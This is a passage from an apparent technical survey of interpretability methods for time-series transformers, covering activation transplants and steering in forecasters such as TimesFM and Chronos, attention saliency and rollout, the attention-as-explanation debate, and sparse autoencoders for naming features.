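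### Transplanting a rule from one history to another

Dai and colleagues ran a much better controlled transplant in TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos 2, using their opposite-rule series, whose last 96 steps reveal little about the rule. They tested three kinds of rule, in which the next value depends on the previous value, the value eight steps back, or only the sign of the previous value.

For each donor, they ran the model once on 512 steps and once on only the last 96, and subtracted the second activation from the first. The difference is what the older history added. They averaged it over the donors and used it in two ways:

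- **Transfer:** The model receives only 96 steps of a new series. Dai and colleagues add the donors' difference to its activations and check whether the forecast improves.
- **Recovery:** The model receives all 512 steps of a series. They overwrite part of its activations with those from a 96-step run, which erases what the older history contributed there, and then add the donors' difference.

In TimesFM 2.5, the intervention changes activations after the sixth layer on the last three tokens, which cover the final 96 steps. This location was chosen on separate development data. The table shows the error against the best possible forecast of the next value. Opposite-rule donors are equally realistic but carry the wrong rule. The random change is the same size as the donors' difference. The shuffled donors have their older values in random order.

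| Model and test | No donor | Same rule | Opposite rule | Random change | Shuffled history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM 2.5, transfer | 0.278 | 0.257 | 0.303 | 0.315 | 0.268 |
| TimesFM 2.5, recovery | 0.258 | 0.237 | 0.292 | 0.295 | 0.251 |
| Chronos 2, transfer | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.300 | 0.287 | 0.291 |
| Chronos 2, recovery | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.204 | 0.210 | 0.205 |

In TimesFM 2.5, transplanting activations for the right rule lowered the error in the transfer test by 7.5%, and transplanting those for the wrong rule raised it by 9%. Same-rule donors beat opposite-rule donors in all 324 comparisons across three layers and three strengths. This is good evidence that the transplanted activations carry the rule. But shuffled donors gave about half of the improvement in the transfer test and a third in the recovery test, so not all of the benefit comes from the rule. Part of it may come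 from making the activations look like those from a longer input.

The recovery test gives better evidence of what the model normally does. With its full history, TimesFM 2.5 had an average error of 0.208. Erasing the history's contribution at these three tokens raised the error to 0.258, so the model had been using something stored there. The replacement activations came from a real run rather than being set to zero, which makes it less likely that an unfamiliar state caused the increase. Activations from donors that were different series and shared only the rule then restored 42% of the lost accuracy.

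The results for Chronos 2 are weaker. In the recovery test, same-rule donors lowered the error by 6.0%. The opposite-rule and shuffled controls lowered it by 3.0% and 2.9%, so about half of the improvement doesn't depend on having the right rule.

In the transfer test, same-rule donors left the error of Chronos 2 unchanged. Dai and colleagues explain this by splitting the error into two parts. If the right answer is *q* under one rule and −*q* under the other, the model's two predictions should average to zero and lie *q* on either side of it. With *f*₊ and *f*₋ as the predictions, *m* as their average and *d* as half the difference between them, the mean squared error is

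((*f*₊ − *q*)² + (*f*₋ + *q*)²) / 2 = *m*² + (*d* − *q*)².

Suppose *q* is 0.6 and the predictions are 0.5 and −0.1. Then *m* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.3, so the shared offset contributes 0.04 to the error and the weak response to the rule contributes 0.09. In Chronos 2, the transplant improved the response to the rule but also shifted both predictions in the same direction, which cancelled the gain. The total error can therefore stay the same even when the transplant transfers information.

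The test covers only next-value prediction in artificial series with simple rules. Within those limits, the recovery results in TimesFM 2.5 are the strongest evidence here that a pretrained forecaster uses a specific piece of information at a specific place.

### Steering with trend and periodicity

Steering needs no donor run at the time of the forecast. Wiliński and colleagues generated two sets of synthetic series, for example sine waves and constant series, and recorded the activations of MOMENT and Chronos. At each layer and position, they subtracted the median activation for the constant series from the median for the sine waves. During a forecast, they then added this difference, *S*, to the activations *h* of a new series:

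*h* ← *h* + λ*S*,

where λ sets the strength. In this way they steered the models to add a cycle or an upward trend to the output for a constant series. They also combined directions to aim for both at once.

They steered all tokens in all layers and found this more effective than steering a single token. One likely reason is that a cycle is a relation between many time steps. A single changed token would look like a brief disturbance, and later attention layers could still draw on the other tokens, which would represent a constant series.

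Having to steer every token also makes the result harder to interpret, because *S* has a separate vector for each position. In Wiliński and colleagues' formula for their sine waves, every wave starts at the same point in its cycle. If the waves also have similar periods, the vectors in *S* will trace a wave across positions. Adding *S* could then amount to adding an encoded sine wave to the input, which any competent forecaster would continue. A stricter test would add the same vector at every position, so that the intervention couldn't supply the timing of the cycle.

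Wiliński and colleagues chose where to look for concepts by measuring how well each layer and token separates the two sets of series. They divided the squared distance between the average activations by the sum of the variances within the sets. For example, averages of 5 and 1 with variances of 2 each give a score of 16/4 = 4. Neither a high score nor successful steering shows that the model relies on the direction when it forecasts a real cycle. Testing this would require removing the direction from a run on a periodic series and checking whether the cycle disappears from the forecast while other features, such as the trend, survive. Removing random directions of the same size would serve as a control. Mishra similarly ablates single sparse-autoencoder features in Chronos.

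### When a forecast ignores what the model encodes

In *Dynamical Parameters*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a model's activations contain a property and whether its forecast responds to it. They tested nine pretrained forecasters, eight of them transformers, on synthetic series with known properties such as slope, frequency or decay rate.

To measure the response, they generated pairs of series that differ in one property but share everything else, including the random noise. For example, if the slope increases, the forecast should become steeper by a known amount. A response of 1 matches a reference forecaster that is given the formula behind the series, 0 means no response in the right direction, and a negative number means the forecast moves the wrong way. To test whether the property can be read from the activations, they trained a linear probe on them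 and compared its accuracy with that of a similar reference.

Across seven properties and nine models, the property was almost perfectly readable, with a score above 0.95, in 42 of 63 cases. The median response was only 0.46. Of the 42 readable cases, 20 had a response below 0.5, including five in which the forecast moved the wrong way. The results for slope show how far the two measures can diverge:

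| Model | Slope readable from activations | Response of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 |

A probe can recover the slope almost perfectly from Timer-XL, yet the model forecasts a change in the wrong direction. TimesFM 3's forecasts respond almost exactly as they should, although a linear probe recovers the slope poorly and a nonlinear probe did not fix this. Poor probe results therefore don't show that a model fails to use a property.

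Yang and colleagues then edited the activations to produce the missing response. They computed the Jacobian *J*, a matrix that gives the change in the forecast for any small change in the activations, and solved for a small edit *v* that makes *Jv* close to the desired change. Suppose the activation has two dimensions, the forecast is a single number, and *J* = (2, 0). An edit of (0.5, 0) raises the forecast by 1. If a steeper slope in the input changes the activation by (0.1, 3), the forecast rises by only 0.2. A probe could easily detect this change in the activation, but nearly all of it lies in a dimension that doesn't affect the forecast.

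The edits worked in all 63 cases, with a median response of 1.00 and little error in the shape of the forecast. However, the shuffled controls suggest that this success doesn't prove the models encode the right response. Yang and colleagues repeated the calculation with the desired changes swapped between inputs, so that each edit aimed at the wrong response. The edits needed a median of 16 shared directions to keep 90% of their effect for both the correct and the swapped targets, and the two counts were equal in 51 of the 63 cases.

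The number 16 probably comes from the length of the forecasts, which is 16 steps. For any one input, all possible edits of this kind lie in a space of at most 16 dimensions, whatever the target. If the Jacobian is similar across inputs, about 16 shared directions will suffice for any set of responses, right or wrong. In that case, the small number of directions reflects the forecast length rather than an organised representation of slope or frequency.

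In another experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a linear readout to predict the required edit from the unedited activation alone, then applied it to new series. The median response was 0.58, compared with 0.23 for a fixed direction used for every input. The predicted edits did better in 56 of 63 cases, even though the fixed direction was given the correct size for each edit. The activations therefore contain information about which edit a particular series needs. But the readout, which is not part of the forecaster, turns this information into a change of forecast. Yang and colleagues say that an effective edit doesn't establish that the model naturally uses the edit's direction.

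They explain the weak responses by comparing the required edits with the changes that the inputs cause. The median cosine between the two was 0.028, and 99.6% of the squared size of the input-driven changes lay in directions with no immediate effect on the forecast. Both figures are close to what random directions would give. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, the width of several of these models, typically have a cosine of about ±0.04, and with only 16 output values, about 98% of a random change's squared size would also have no immediate effect. Going by the Jacobian, the input-driven changes would produce a median response of only 0.28, a more informative figure than either of these. The information reaches the layer, but mostly in a form that the later layers don't turn into the right forecast.

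The gap also appears on real data. When Yang and colleagues added trends and sine waves to windows of the ETTh1 benchmark, a probe still recovered the added property well, with a median correlation of 0.94. At the highest strength they tested, the response to a trend was −0.62 on ETTh1 and 0.89 on electricity-use data. The background series can therefore reverse the direction of a response, so a steering direction derived from clean synthetic series may not work the same way on real ones.

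## What attention weights show about timesteps

Attention weights are computed in every ordinary run of a model, whereas patching, ablation and steering all need extra runs. The weights are therefore the easiest evidence to collect about which parts of a series a head draws on. But recording them can't show whether the output depends on what the head attended to.

### Averaging an attention table

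A head's weights form a table *A*. Each row holds the weights that one position gives to all positions, and each column holds the weights that one position receives. Attention saliency, as Kalnāre and colleagues define it, is the average of a column:

*S*ₜ = (1/*T*) Σᵢ *A*ᵢₜ,

where *T* is the number of positions. Each row sums to one, so the scores do too. In the Leiden classifier, which has 25 positions, a head that attends equally to everything gives each timestep a score of 0.04. Here is an invented head with three timesteps:

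| | Weight on first step | Weight on second step | Weight on third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Second position | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Third position | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Saliency | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The third timestep has the highest score. But a head that used the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 at all three positions would give the same scores, even though, unlike this one, it would write the same average everywhere. The ranking can also be wrong for the position whose output the model uses. If the rest of the model used only the third position's output, only the last row of weights would matter, and the third timestep has the smallest weight in that row. A decoder-only forecaster such as TimesFM likewise uses only the final position's output from its last layer to predict the next values.

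Decoder-only models also skew the average toward earlier tokens, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. With three tokens and even attention, the rows are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and averaging each column gives scores of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. The first token seems to matter most, although the head weights all available tokens equally. Scores from such a model should be compared with this baseline, which falls with position, rather than with 1/*T*.

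Saliency also doesn't account for the size of the value vectors. If those in the example have lengths of 10, 1 and 1, multiplying them by the scores gives 2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the timestep with the lowest score contributes the most. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports a similar pattern in GPT-2, where tokens that receive little attention can have much larger value vectors. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the weighted vector that each token contributes. This is a clear improvement and needs no extra runs, but a long vector can still point in a direction that later layers don't use.

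The meaning of a high attention score depends on what the tokens represent. In the Leiden classifier, a score applies to one audio frame, blurred over nine by the convolutions, and all 12 channels share it. In PatchTST, a score covers 16 consecutive points of one variable and doesn't distinguish between them. Chronos has a score for each value, but the rows in its decoder's cross-attention are forecast steps, so averaging over them mixes the near and far future. In iTransformer, the scores rank variables and contain no information about timesteps.

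### Attention across several layers

Tokens in later layers already mix many positions, so attention to the token at position 20 isn't necessarily attention to what happened at timestep 20. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. Rollout combines each layer's attention table with the identity matrix *I*, which represents the residual stream carrying every token forward unchanged, and then multiplies the layers together. In the version that *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes, the two parts count equally:

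*R* = *B*ₙ ⋯ *B*₂*B*₁, where *B* = 0.5*A* + 0.5*I*.

Suppose in layer 1 the second token attends only to the first, and the third only to itself. In layer 2 the third token attends only to the second. A saliency score based on layer 2 alone is zero for the first token's contribution to the third, even though the first token reaches it through the second. In rollout, half of the third token's final vector comes from its own earlier state and half from the second token's, which is an equal mix of the first and second tokens. The first, second and third tokens therefore have shares of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

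The equal split is set by convention rather than measured, and rollout leaves out the value vectors, the normalisation and the FFNs. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which applies the method to a transformer for regression, accepts that attention matrices alone can't describe how the hidden states evolve. It treats *R* only as a summary of the exchange through attention.

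*Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) uses rollout on a two-layer model of dynamical systems. It averages *R* over many test series to see how influence is spread over lags (distances into the past). Averaging removes the quirks of individual series that a plot of one recording would include. The paper also uses the stable rank of *R* to estimate how many dimensions the model works with. This estimate depends partly on the residual term. If attention contributed almost nothing, *R* would be close to the identity matrix, whose stable rank equals the number of positions.

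### Late timesteps in the Leiden classifier

Kalnāre and colleagues plotted saliency for head 6 in layer 0, the head with the largest patching effect in their main pair. They describe the scores as concentrated at a few timesteps, most notably some of the final ones. They did not publish the scores as numbers or compute a correlation with the patching effects.

The two methods agree only loosely. Patching this head singled out timesteps 1, 16, 21 and 23. The last two are near the end, but nothing in the description of the saliency scores points to timesteps 1 and 16. The patching effects also vary near the end, from 0.053 at timestep 21 to 0.008 at 22 and 0.058 at 23.

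A correlation would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the two methods measure different things at a timestep. Saliency at timestep 21 comes from a column of the table, which shows how much all positions take from timestep 21. The patching experiment replaced the head's output at timestep 21, which corresponds to a row, or what that position takes from everywhere else. In the three-step example, the third timestep has the highest saliency, but patching the head's output there would mostly bring in information from the second. The two results wouldn't have to match even if attention weights were a perfect guide to importance.

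A fairer comparison would copy in the clean value vector of a single timestep before the head computes its averages. Every position that attends to that timestep would then receive the clean vector, and the effect could be compared with the column score.

The final positions are probably padding, which makes the saliency result even harder to interpret. Padded positions also have their own attention rows, about ten of the 25 in a recording of average length, so some of the late peak could be padding attending to padding. Averaging only the speech rows would show whether the speech frames also attend to the end.

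Kalnāre and colleagues warn that saliency doesn't imply causation, since attention weights may reflect routing or normalisation, and they cite earlier studies of language models.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Those studies mostly date from 2019 and used models older than today's large transformers. A typical model had a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word and produces one vector per word, followed by a single attention layer that averaged the vectors for a classifier.

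Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should rank words much as other measures of importance do. They compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On their classification datasets, the average τ ranged from 0.07 to 0.49. When they replaced the recurrent network with a layer that processes each word separately, the average rose to between 0.60 and 0.79 on the same datasets. Attention therefore agreed better with gradients when each vector represented only its own word. In time-series transformers, every layer after the first attends to vectors that already mix many positions, and in the Leiden classifier even the first layer does.

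Jain and Wallace also looked for alternative weights that leave the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the output at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights for this review typically changed the output by only 0.006.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items instead. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. As a control, they did the same with a randomly chosen item. The table gives the percentage of test texts for their recurrent models:

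| Dataset | Only removing the top item changes the decision | Only removing the random item does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 87.7 |

Serrano and Smith found that the most-attended item matters more than a random one, but removing it usually doesn't change the model's decision. One reason is that several sentences in a text may each be enough to identify its topic. When they removed items in ranked order until the decision changed, ranking by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking by attention. They concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

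Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted that the correlations were weak but rejected the argument from alternative weights. They argued that attention offers one explanation, which need not be the only possible one. Jain and Wallace had also altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

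Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed checking first whether a task needs attention. When they trained models with equal attention weights on every word, the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes dataset but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset. Changing the weights on the news data therefore makes little difference, as expected, and they argue that attention is not an explanation when the task doesn't need it.

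One way to test whether attention weights contain useful information is to give them to a simpler classifier that processes each word on its own. On the diabetes data, this classifier scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.753 with weights from the recurrent model. It scored only 0.503 with weights from a second model, trained to make similar predictions to the recurrent model but attend differently, so the recurrent model's weights were evidently not arbitrary.

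The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. Attention weights carry some information about importance, but they are not reliable enough to explain a single prediction. Transformers give more reason for caution because they have many heads and a residual stream that bypasses them all. The equal-weights check is the easiest part of the debate to apply to forecasting. Liang and colleagues found that PatchTST forecasts about as well with equal attention weights as with learned ones on several benchmarks, so a saliency map of the learned weights would explain little about its performance there.

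### Tests on time series

Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, tested whether the most-attended points are enough to classify a series. They worked mainly with single-variable datasets, mapped the values to a few symbols, and trained a small transformer on each dataset. They then merged the attention matrices of all heads and layers into one, removed the points with little attention, filled the gaps by interpolation, and trained a new model on the simplified series. Without retraining, the original model might fail on the simplified series only because they look unfamiliar.

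Schwenke and Atzmueller report that the simplified series were much less complex while accuracy stayed similar. This is good evidence that the attended points contain enough information for the task. It is weaker evidence that the original model relied on them, because a new model trained on the simplified series can learn a different solution. Schwenke and Atzmueller also point out that neighbouring points in a time series tend to carry the same information. Interpolation may therefore restore much of what was removed. The fairest baseline is a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen or evenly spaced points.

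The merging method also affects which points are kept. If two heads give one point weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and another point 0.5 and 0.5, the sums are equal, but the maximum is 0.9 for the first point and 0.5 for the second. Schwenke and Atzmueller tried both sums and maxima.

Their second method builds a table for each class, which they call a global coherence representation. The table collects the attention between each pair of symbols at each pair of positions over the training series, and the method can classify a new series by how well it fits each class's table. Each table describes a whole class, which a plot of two recordings can't do. They also propose comparing the merged tables of separately trained models. If two models differ more on the same series than one model differs between classes, the attention pattern is a poor guide to the task. The Leiden saliency result comes from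 a single trained model, so it would benefit from the same check.

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested saliency methods based on gradients or on changing the input, not on attention weights, using data where they knew which inputs mattered. Most of the synthetic series had 50 channels and 50 timesteps, and the two classes differed only in a known region, where the values were shifted up for one class and down for the other. The models, which included transformers, classified more than 95% of the series correctly.

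The saliency methods usually found the right timesteps but then marked nearly every channel at those timesteps as important, so in many cases they did little better overall than a random ranking. Ismail and colleagues improved the maps by scoring timesteps and channels separately. They first masked each timestep and measured how much the saliency map changed, then masked individual channels only at the timesteps that mattered. For gradients on a convolutional network, a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, rose modestly, from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another.

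When each token is a whole timestep, attention saliency doesn't score individual channels, so it can't confuse them in this way. For example, a peak at timestep 21 in the Leiden classifier doesn't show which of the 12 channels the head used.

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) compared attention in two pretrained forecasters, Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, on 1,000 series. Chronos concentrated its attention on nearby tokens, while Chronos-Bolt spread it more evenly.

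One of their examples shows attention weights at their most useful. The input was a wave that grew until the middle of the series and then shrank. Chronos's cross-attention concentrated on an early stretch that resembled the latest one, and the model forecast a growing wave like the one that had followed the early stretch. The wave actually kept shrinking, which Chronos-Bolt, attending mostly to the recent past, forecast fairly well. The weights suggest that Chronos erred by copying what followed the early stretch, which fits the copying heads that Bao and colleagues found by ablation. Blocking attention to that stretch would test this explanation directly.

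A regular pattern of attention doesn't show that a model has picked up every cycle in the data. Yu and colleagues gave Chronos-Bolt, with 16 points per token, the sum of a slow wave of frequency 8 and a fast wave of frequency 117. The attention followed the slow wave, and the model forecast the fast one poorly. When the fast wave's frequency was 128, an exact multiple of 8, the forecast was much better because tokens at the same point in the slow cycle then also contained the same stretch of the fast wave.

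### Heads that write little and tokens without a time

Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head has a complete attention table even if it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, measured how much heads add by dividing the length of each head's output by the length of the residual stream, and averaging over a dataset:

relative output norm = average of ‖*o*‖ / ‖*x*‖.

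On weather and electricity-transformer data, about half of the heads in the largest Time-MoE model tested and 30% of those in Moirai-large were below 1%. Every head in a PatchTST trained for the task reached at least 3%. A saliency plot from a pretrained model can therefore show a striking pattern for a head that has hardly any output. Plots from small, specialised models largely avoid this problem. Rollout has a related problem because it gives attention half the weight in every layer, however small the heads' output is.

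As with whole layers, a small contribution from a head can still matter to the forecast, and many small contributions can add up. Zhao and colleagues found that removing less important components before fine-tuning usually improved forecasts, but they chose the components by their estimated effect on the loss, not by output norm. A small norm is best treated as a warning that the head's attention pattern may not matter, which ablation can then test.

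Some tokens that receive attention don't correspond to any time. Chronos-Bolt adds a register token to the end of its input to gather information about the whole series. Yu and colleagues found that other positions also attend to this token, and that its value vector can disrupt periodic patterns. They fed a sine wave to a version of Chronos-Bolt in which each token covers one timestep, and examined the 64 output dimensions of one head in the first layer. Some dimensions kept the wave's regular shape, but those where the register token's value was large lost it.

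If a position gives the register token an attention weight of 0.5, and the token's value is 4 in one dimension and 0.01 in another, the token adds 2 to the first dimension and 0.005 to the second. The attention weight is the same for both, so a saliency plot can't show which dimension was damaged. When Yu and colleagues blocked other positions from attending to the register token, but still let the register token attend to them, the periodic patterns survived much better. Their detailed case covers one head and one sine wave, and it measures damage to the activations, not to the forecast.

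Register tokens also affect how researchers should present saliency. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the register token, the scores for the real timesteps sum to 0.4. Leaving out the register token and rescaling the remaining scores to sum to one would make the head seem far more focused on the series than it is.

### Choosing what to patch

Saliency is most useful for deciding which interventions to run. One run produces all the saliency scores for an input, while patching every head at every position takes a separate run for each combination. Patching them all takes little compute for the Leiden classifier, but Moirai-large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so an input of 512 tokens would require 196,608 patched runs for each pair of inputs.

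A researcher could first set aside heads with negligible output, then rank tokens by attention weight multiplied by the length of the value vector. This keeps tokens with low weights but large value vectors, which ranking by attention weight alone would miss. Where only some positions feed the output, the rows of the attention matrix should stay separate. The researcher could then replace the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens with those from another run, and do the same for an equal number of random tokens. If replacing the random tokens' vectors changes the output just as much, the attention pattern is not a useful guide to which tokens affect the output most.

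Attention weights can also rule out tokens as important inputs to a head. If every position gives a token almost no weight, and the token's value vector has no larger a norm than the others, the token contributes almost nothing through that head. It may still affect the output through other heads or the residual stream.

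## Training sparse autoencoders on time-series activations and naming their features

Patching and attention weights can point to a layer, a head or a token, but they don't show what the activation vector there represents. The vector for one PatchTST token may encode a slope, a daily cycle and a recent spike together, and no single number in it has to correspond to any one of them. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split such a vector into parts they can examine separately.

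### From an activation to a sparse code

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a code *z*, which has one number per feature and is mostly zeros. The decoder adds up the features' directions in proportion to those numbers. In Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the standard version is

*z* = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*),

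*x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, *d*₁ is the direction of the first feature, *z*₁ is its strength, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. The forecaster or classifier stays frozen. Only the SAE's own weights change during training, to minimise

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which increases with every unit of strength the SAE uses. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs this way on small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Kalnāre and colleagues use the same kind of loss for the Leiden classifier.

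If an activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the SAE can rebuild the activation from the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone with strength 5. The penalty is 7λ for the first option and 5λ for the second, so it favours the single feature. A dictionary usually has more directions than the activation has dimensions, so the same vector can be written in many ways, and the penalty determines which one the SAE learns to use. Every direction must have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could halve all the strengths and double the length of every direction, lowering the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

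The L1 penalty also makes the strengths too small. With λ = 1 in this example, lowering the strength from 5 to 4.5 adds 0.25 to the reconstruction error but saves 0.5 in penalty. For a single feature with true strength *s*, the loss is (*s* − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at

*z* = *s* − λ/2.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate this shrinkage with a true strength of 1 that becomes 0.5. The size of an event often matters in time series. If the same 0.5 were subtracted from two spikes with true strengths of 1 and 2, they would come out as 0.5 and 1.5. The second would look three times as strong as the first instead of twice, and a spike below 0.5 would disappear.

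Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, remove the penalty altogether. Their TopK SAE keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero:

*z* = TopK(*W*(*x* − *b*)), loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖².

If the rows of *W* are the three directions above and *b* is zero, the encoder computes 3, 4 and 5. With *k* = 1 it keeps only the 5, and the reconstruction is exact. The disadvantage is that the encoder keeps the same number of values for every token, whether the token covers a flat stretch or a sudden jump.

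A gated SAE decides separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is:

*z* = 1[*g*(*x*) > 0] · *m*(*x*).

The first factor is 1 if the gate *g* is positive and 0 otherwise, and *m* gives the strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of *g*, so it no longer pushes the strengths down. A gate that jumps from 0 to 1 gives training no gradient to follow, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues add a third term, in which the positive gate values themselves have to reconstruct *x* through a frozen copy of the decoder:

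loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · (sum of positive gate values) + ‖*x* − *x̂*(gate)‖².

In language models of up to 7 billion parameters, gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard ones to reach similar fidelity. When the gate and the strength estimate share their directions, the encoder reduces to a JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero.

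### Layer, dictionary size and sparsity

Researchers have made very different choices for time-series models:

| SAE | Activations | Features | Active at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalnāre and colleagues | FFN output in the first layer of the Leiden classifier | Over 120 | Set indirectly by λ |
| Mishra | Six points in Chronos-T5-Large | 8,192 at each point | 64 per token |
| *TSAE* | PatchTST's token vectors | 2,048 available to each token | 205 to 251 per token |

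What an SAE's features can describe depends on where in the model its activations come from. Features from an FFN's output describe what that FFN adds, while features from the residual stream describe everything that has accumulated so far. For language models, Gao and colleagues chose a layer three-quarters or five-sixths of the way through, late enough to contain many features but before the model specialises in predicting the next token. Mishra trained a separate SAE at each of the six points. *TimeSAE* (2026) trains an SAE on the input series rather than on activations to explain a black-box predictor, so its features are not components of the predictor's hidden states.

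A larger dictionary lowers the reconstruction error, but this doesn't make the features better. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could give every activation its own direction and reconstruct each one perfectly with a single feature, which would explain nothing. Large dictionaries also tend to contain many dead features, which never activate. In tests without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died. Gao and colleagues cut this to 7% in their largest SAE by starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training dead features on the reconstruction error left by the live ones. Dictionary size can also be a research question, and *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) treats it as one in its tests of PatchTST.

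The number of active features has to stay well below the number of dimensions in the activation, because any vector of 128 numbers can be written exactly with 128 independent directions. Mishra's 64 active features for a vector of 1,024 numbers meet this condition. The more than 200 active features in *TSAE* probably don't, because PatchTST's token vectors usually hold 128 numbers or fewer. At that width, the code is sparse relative to the 2,048 available features but has more non-zero entries than the activation it is meant to simplify.

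### Names for features without words

For language models, researchers can automate the naming. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read passages on which a feature was active, write a description, and use it to predict the feature's strength on other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. One feature, described as the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55, while one for legal terms scored 0.19. Gao and colleagues warn that such descriptions are often too broad. For example, a feature that is active only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop" can score well under the description "stop". Similarly, a time-series feature that responds only to narrow peaks after a flat stretch could easily be named "peaks".

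The simplest way to name a time-series feature is to plot the windows that activate it most strongly and look for a shared shape. But sliding windows overlap, so the ten strongest examples may all show the same event. In *TSAE*, Liu and Xie (2026) therefore take their examples from separate stretches and plot them beside stretches where the feature is nearly inactive. Even then, the cause of the activation may lie outside the plotted window, because attention has already mixed in information from other tokens.

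Mishra uses synthetic series with known properties to name features. The series contain trends, seasonal cycles, level shifts, changes in frequency and noise, and each feature is named after the property its activity correlates with most. If no correlation reaches a threshold, the feature is labelled "unknown". This is quick enough for thousands of features, but it can only find properties on the list, and the properties overlap. A series that steps up also ends higher than it began, so a feature that detects steps will also correlate with "upward trend", and a small difference between the two correlations may decide its name.

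Features can also be named from real data. Liu and Xie compute the slope, volatility, range, curvature and spikiness of each segment and correlate them with the features' strengths. On ETTh1, the strengths of two features had correlations of 0.74 and 0.72 with the steepness of the slope, and those of two others had a correlation of 0.60 with volatility. Even the highest correlation leaves 45% of the variance in strength unexplained. Liu and Xie picked these pairs for their high correlations, so they don't show how well a typical feature matches.

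### A speaker's feature in the Leiden classifier

Kalnāre and colleagues named features by looking at the recordings that activate them most. Their clearest example is unit 15, whose activation reaches 0.635 at timestep 22 of one recording. The recordings that activate it most at that timestep all belong to class 8, and in each of them channels 2, 5 and 9 peak together while channel 7 dips.

The paper argues that the unit has learned something more general than a quirk of one recording, since the pattern recurs across multiple speakers. But each class is a single speaker, so the pattern recurs only across one man's recordings, and timestep 22 is probably padding in most of them.

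The strongest examples show that unit 15 is active for speaker 8, but not how often it is active for the other eight speakers or how many of speaker 8's recordings fail to activate it. A network trained to tell speakers apart can be expected to have some units that respond to a single speaker.

Kalnāre and colleagues also compared the two recordings from their main patching pair. Units 78 and 85 are sharply active in the correctly classified recording of speaker 2. In the recording that the model mistakes for speaker 3, unit 41 is active more broadly instead. The researchers suggest that the model may err because this recording activates features typical of another speaker.

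They propose a causal test for such features but did not run it. The test is to encode an activation, amplify one feature, decode the result, put it back into the classifier and measure the change in the true speaker's probability. As described, the test would also replace the rest of the activation with the SAE's imperfect copy, so some of the change would come from reconstruction error. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this in language models by adding only the difference:

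*x*′ = *x* + (new strength − old strength) · *d*.

With this version, one could lower unit 41 in the misclassified recording to test whether it contributes to the error, and raise units 78 and 85 to test whether they can correct it.

### A dictionary for forecasting models

A standard SAE treats every token alike. It may use the same feature for a slow rise in one variable and a spike in another, and it has no reason to describe two similar neighbouring segments in similar terms. Liu and Xie designed TSAE (October 2026) to address both problems. For a token that belongs to variable *v*, the reconstruction is

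*x̂* = *D* *z* + *D*ᵥ *z*ᵥ + *b*,

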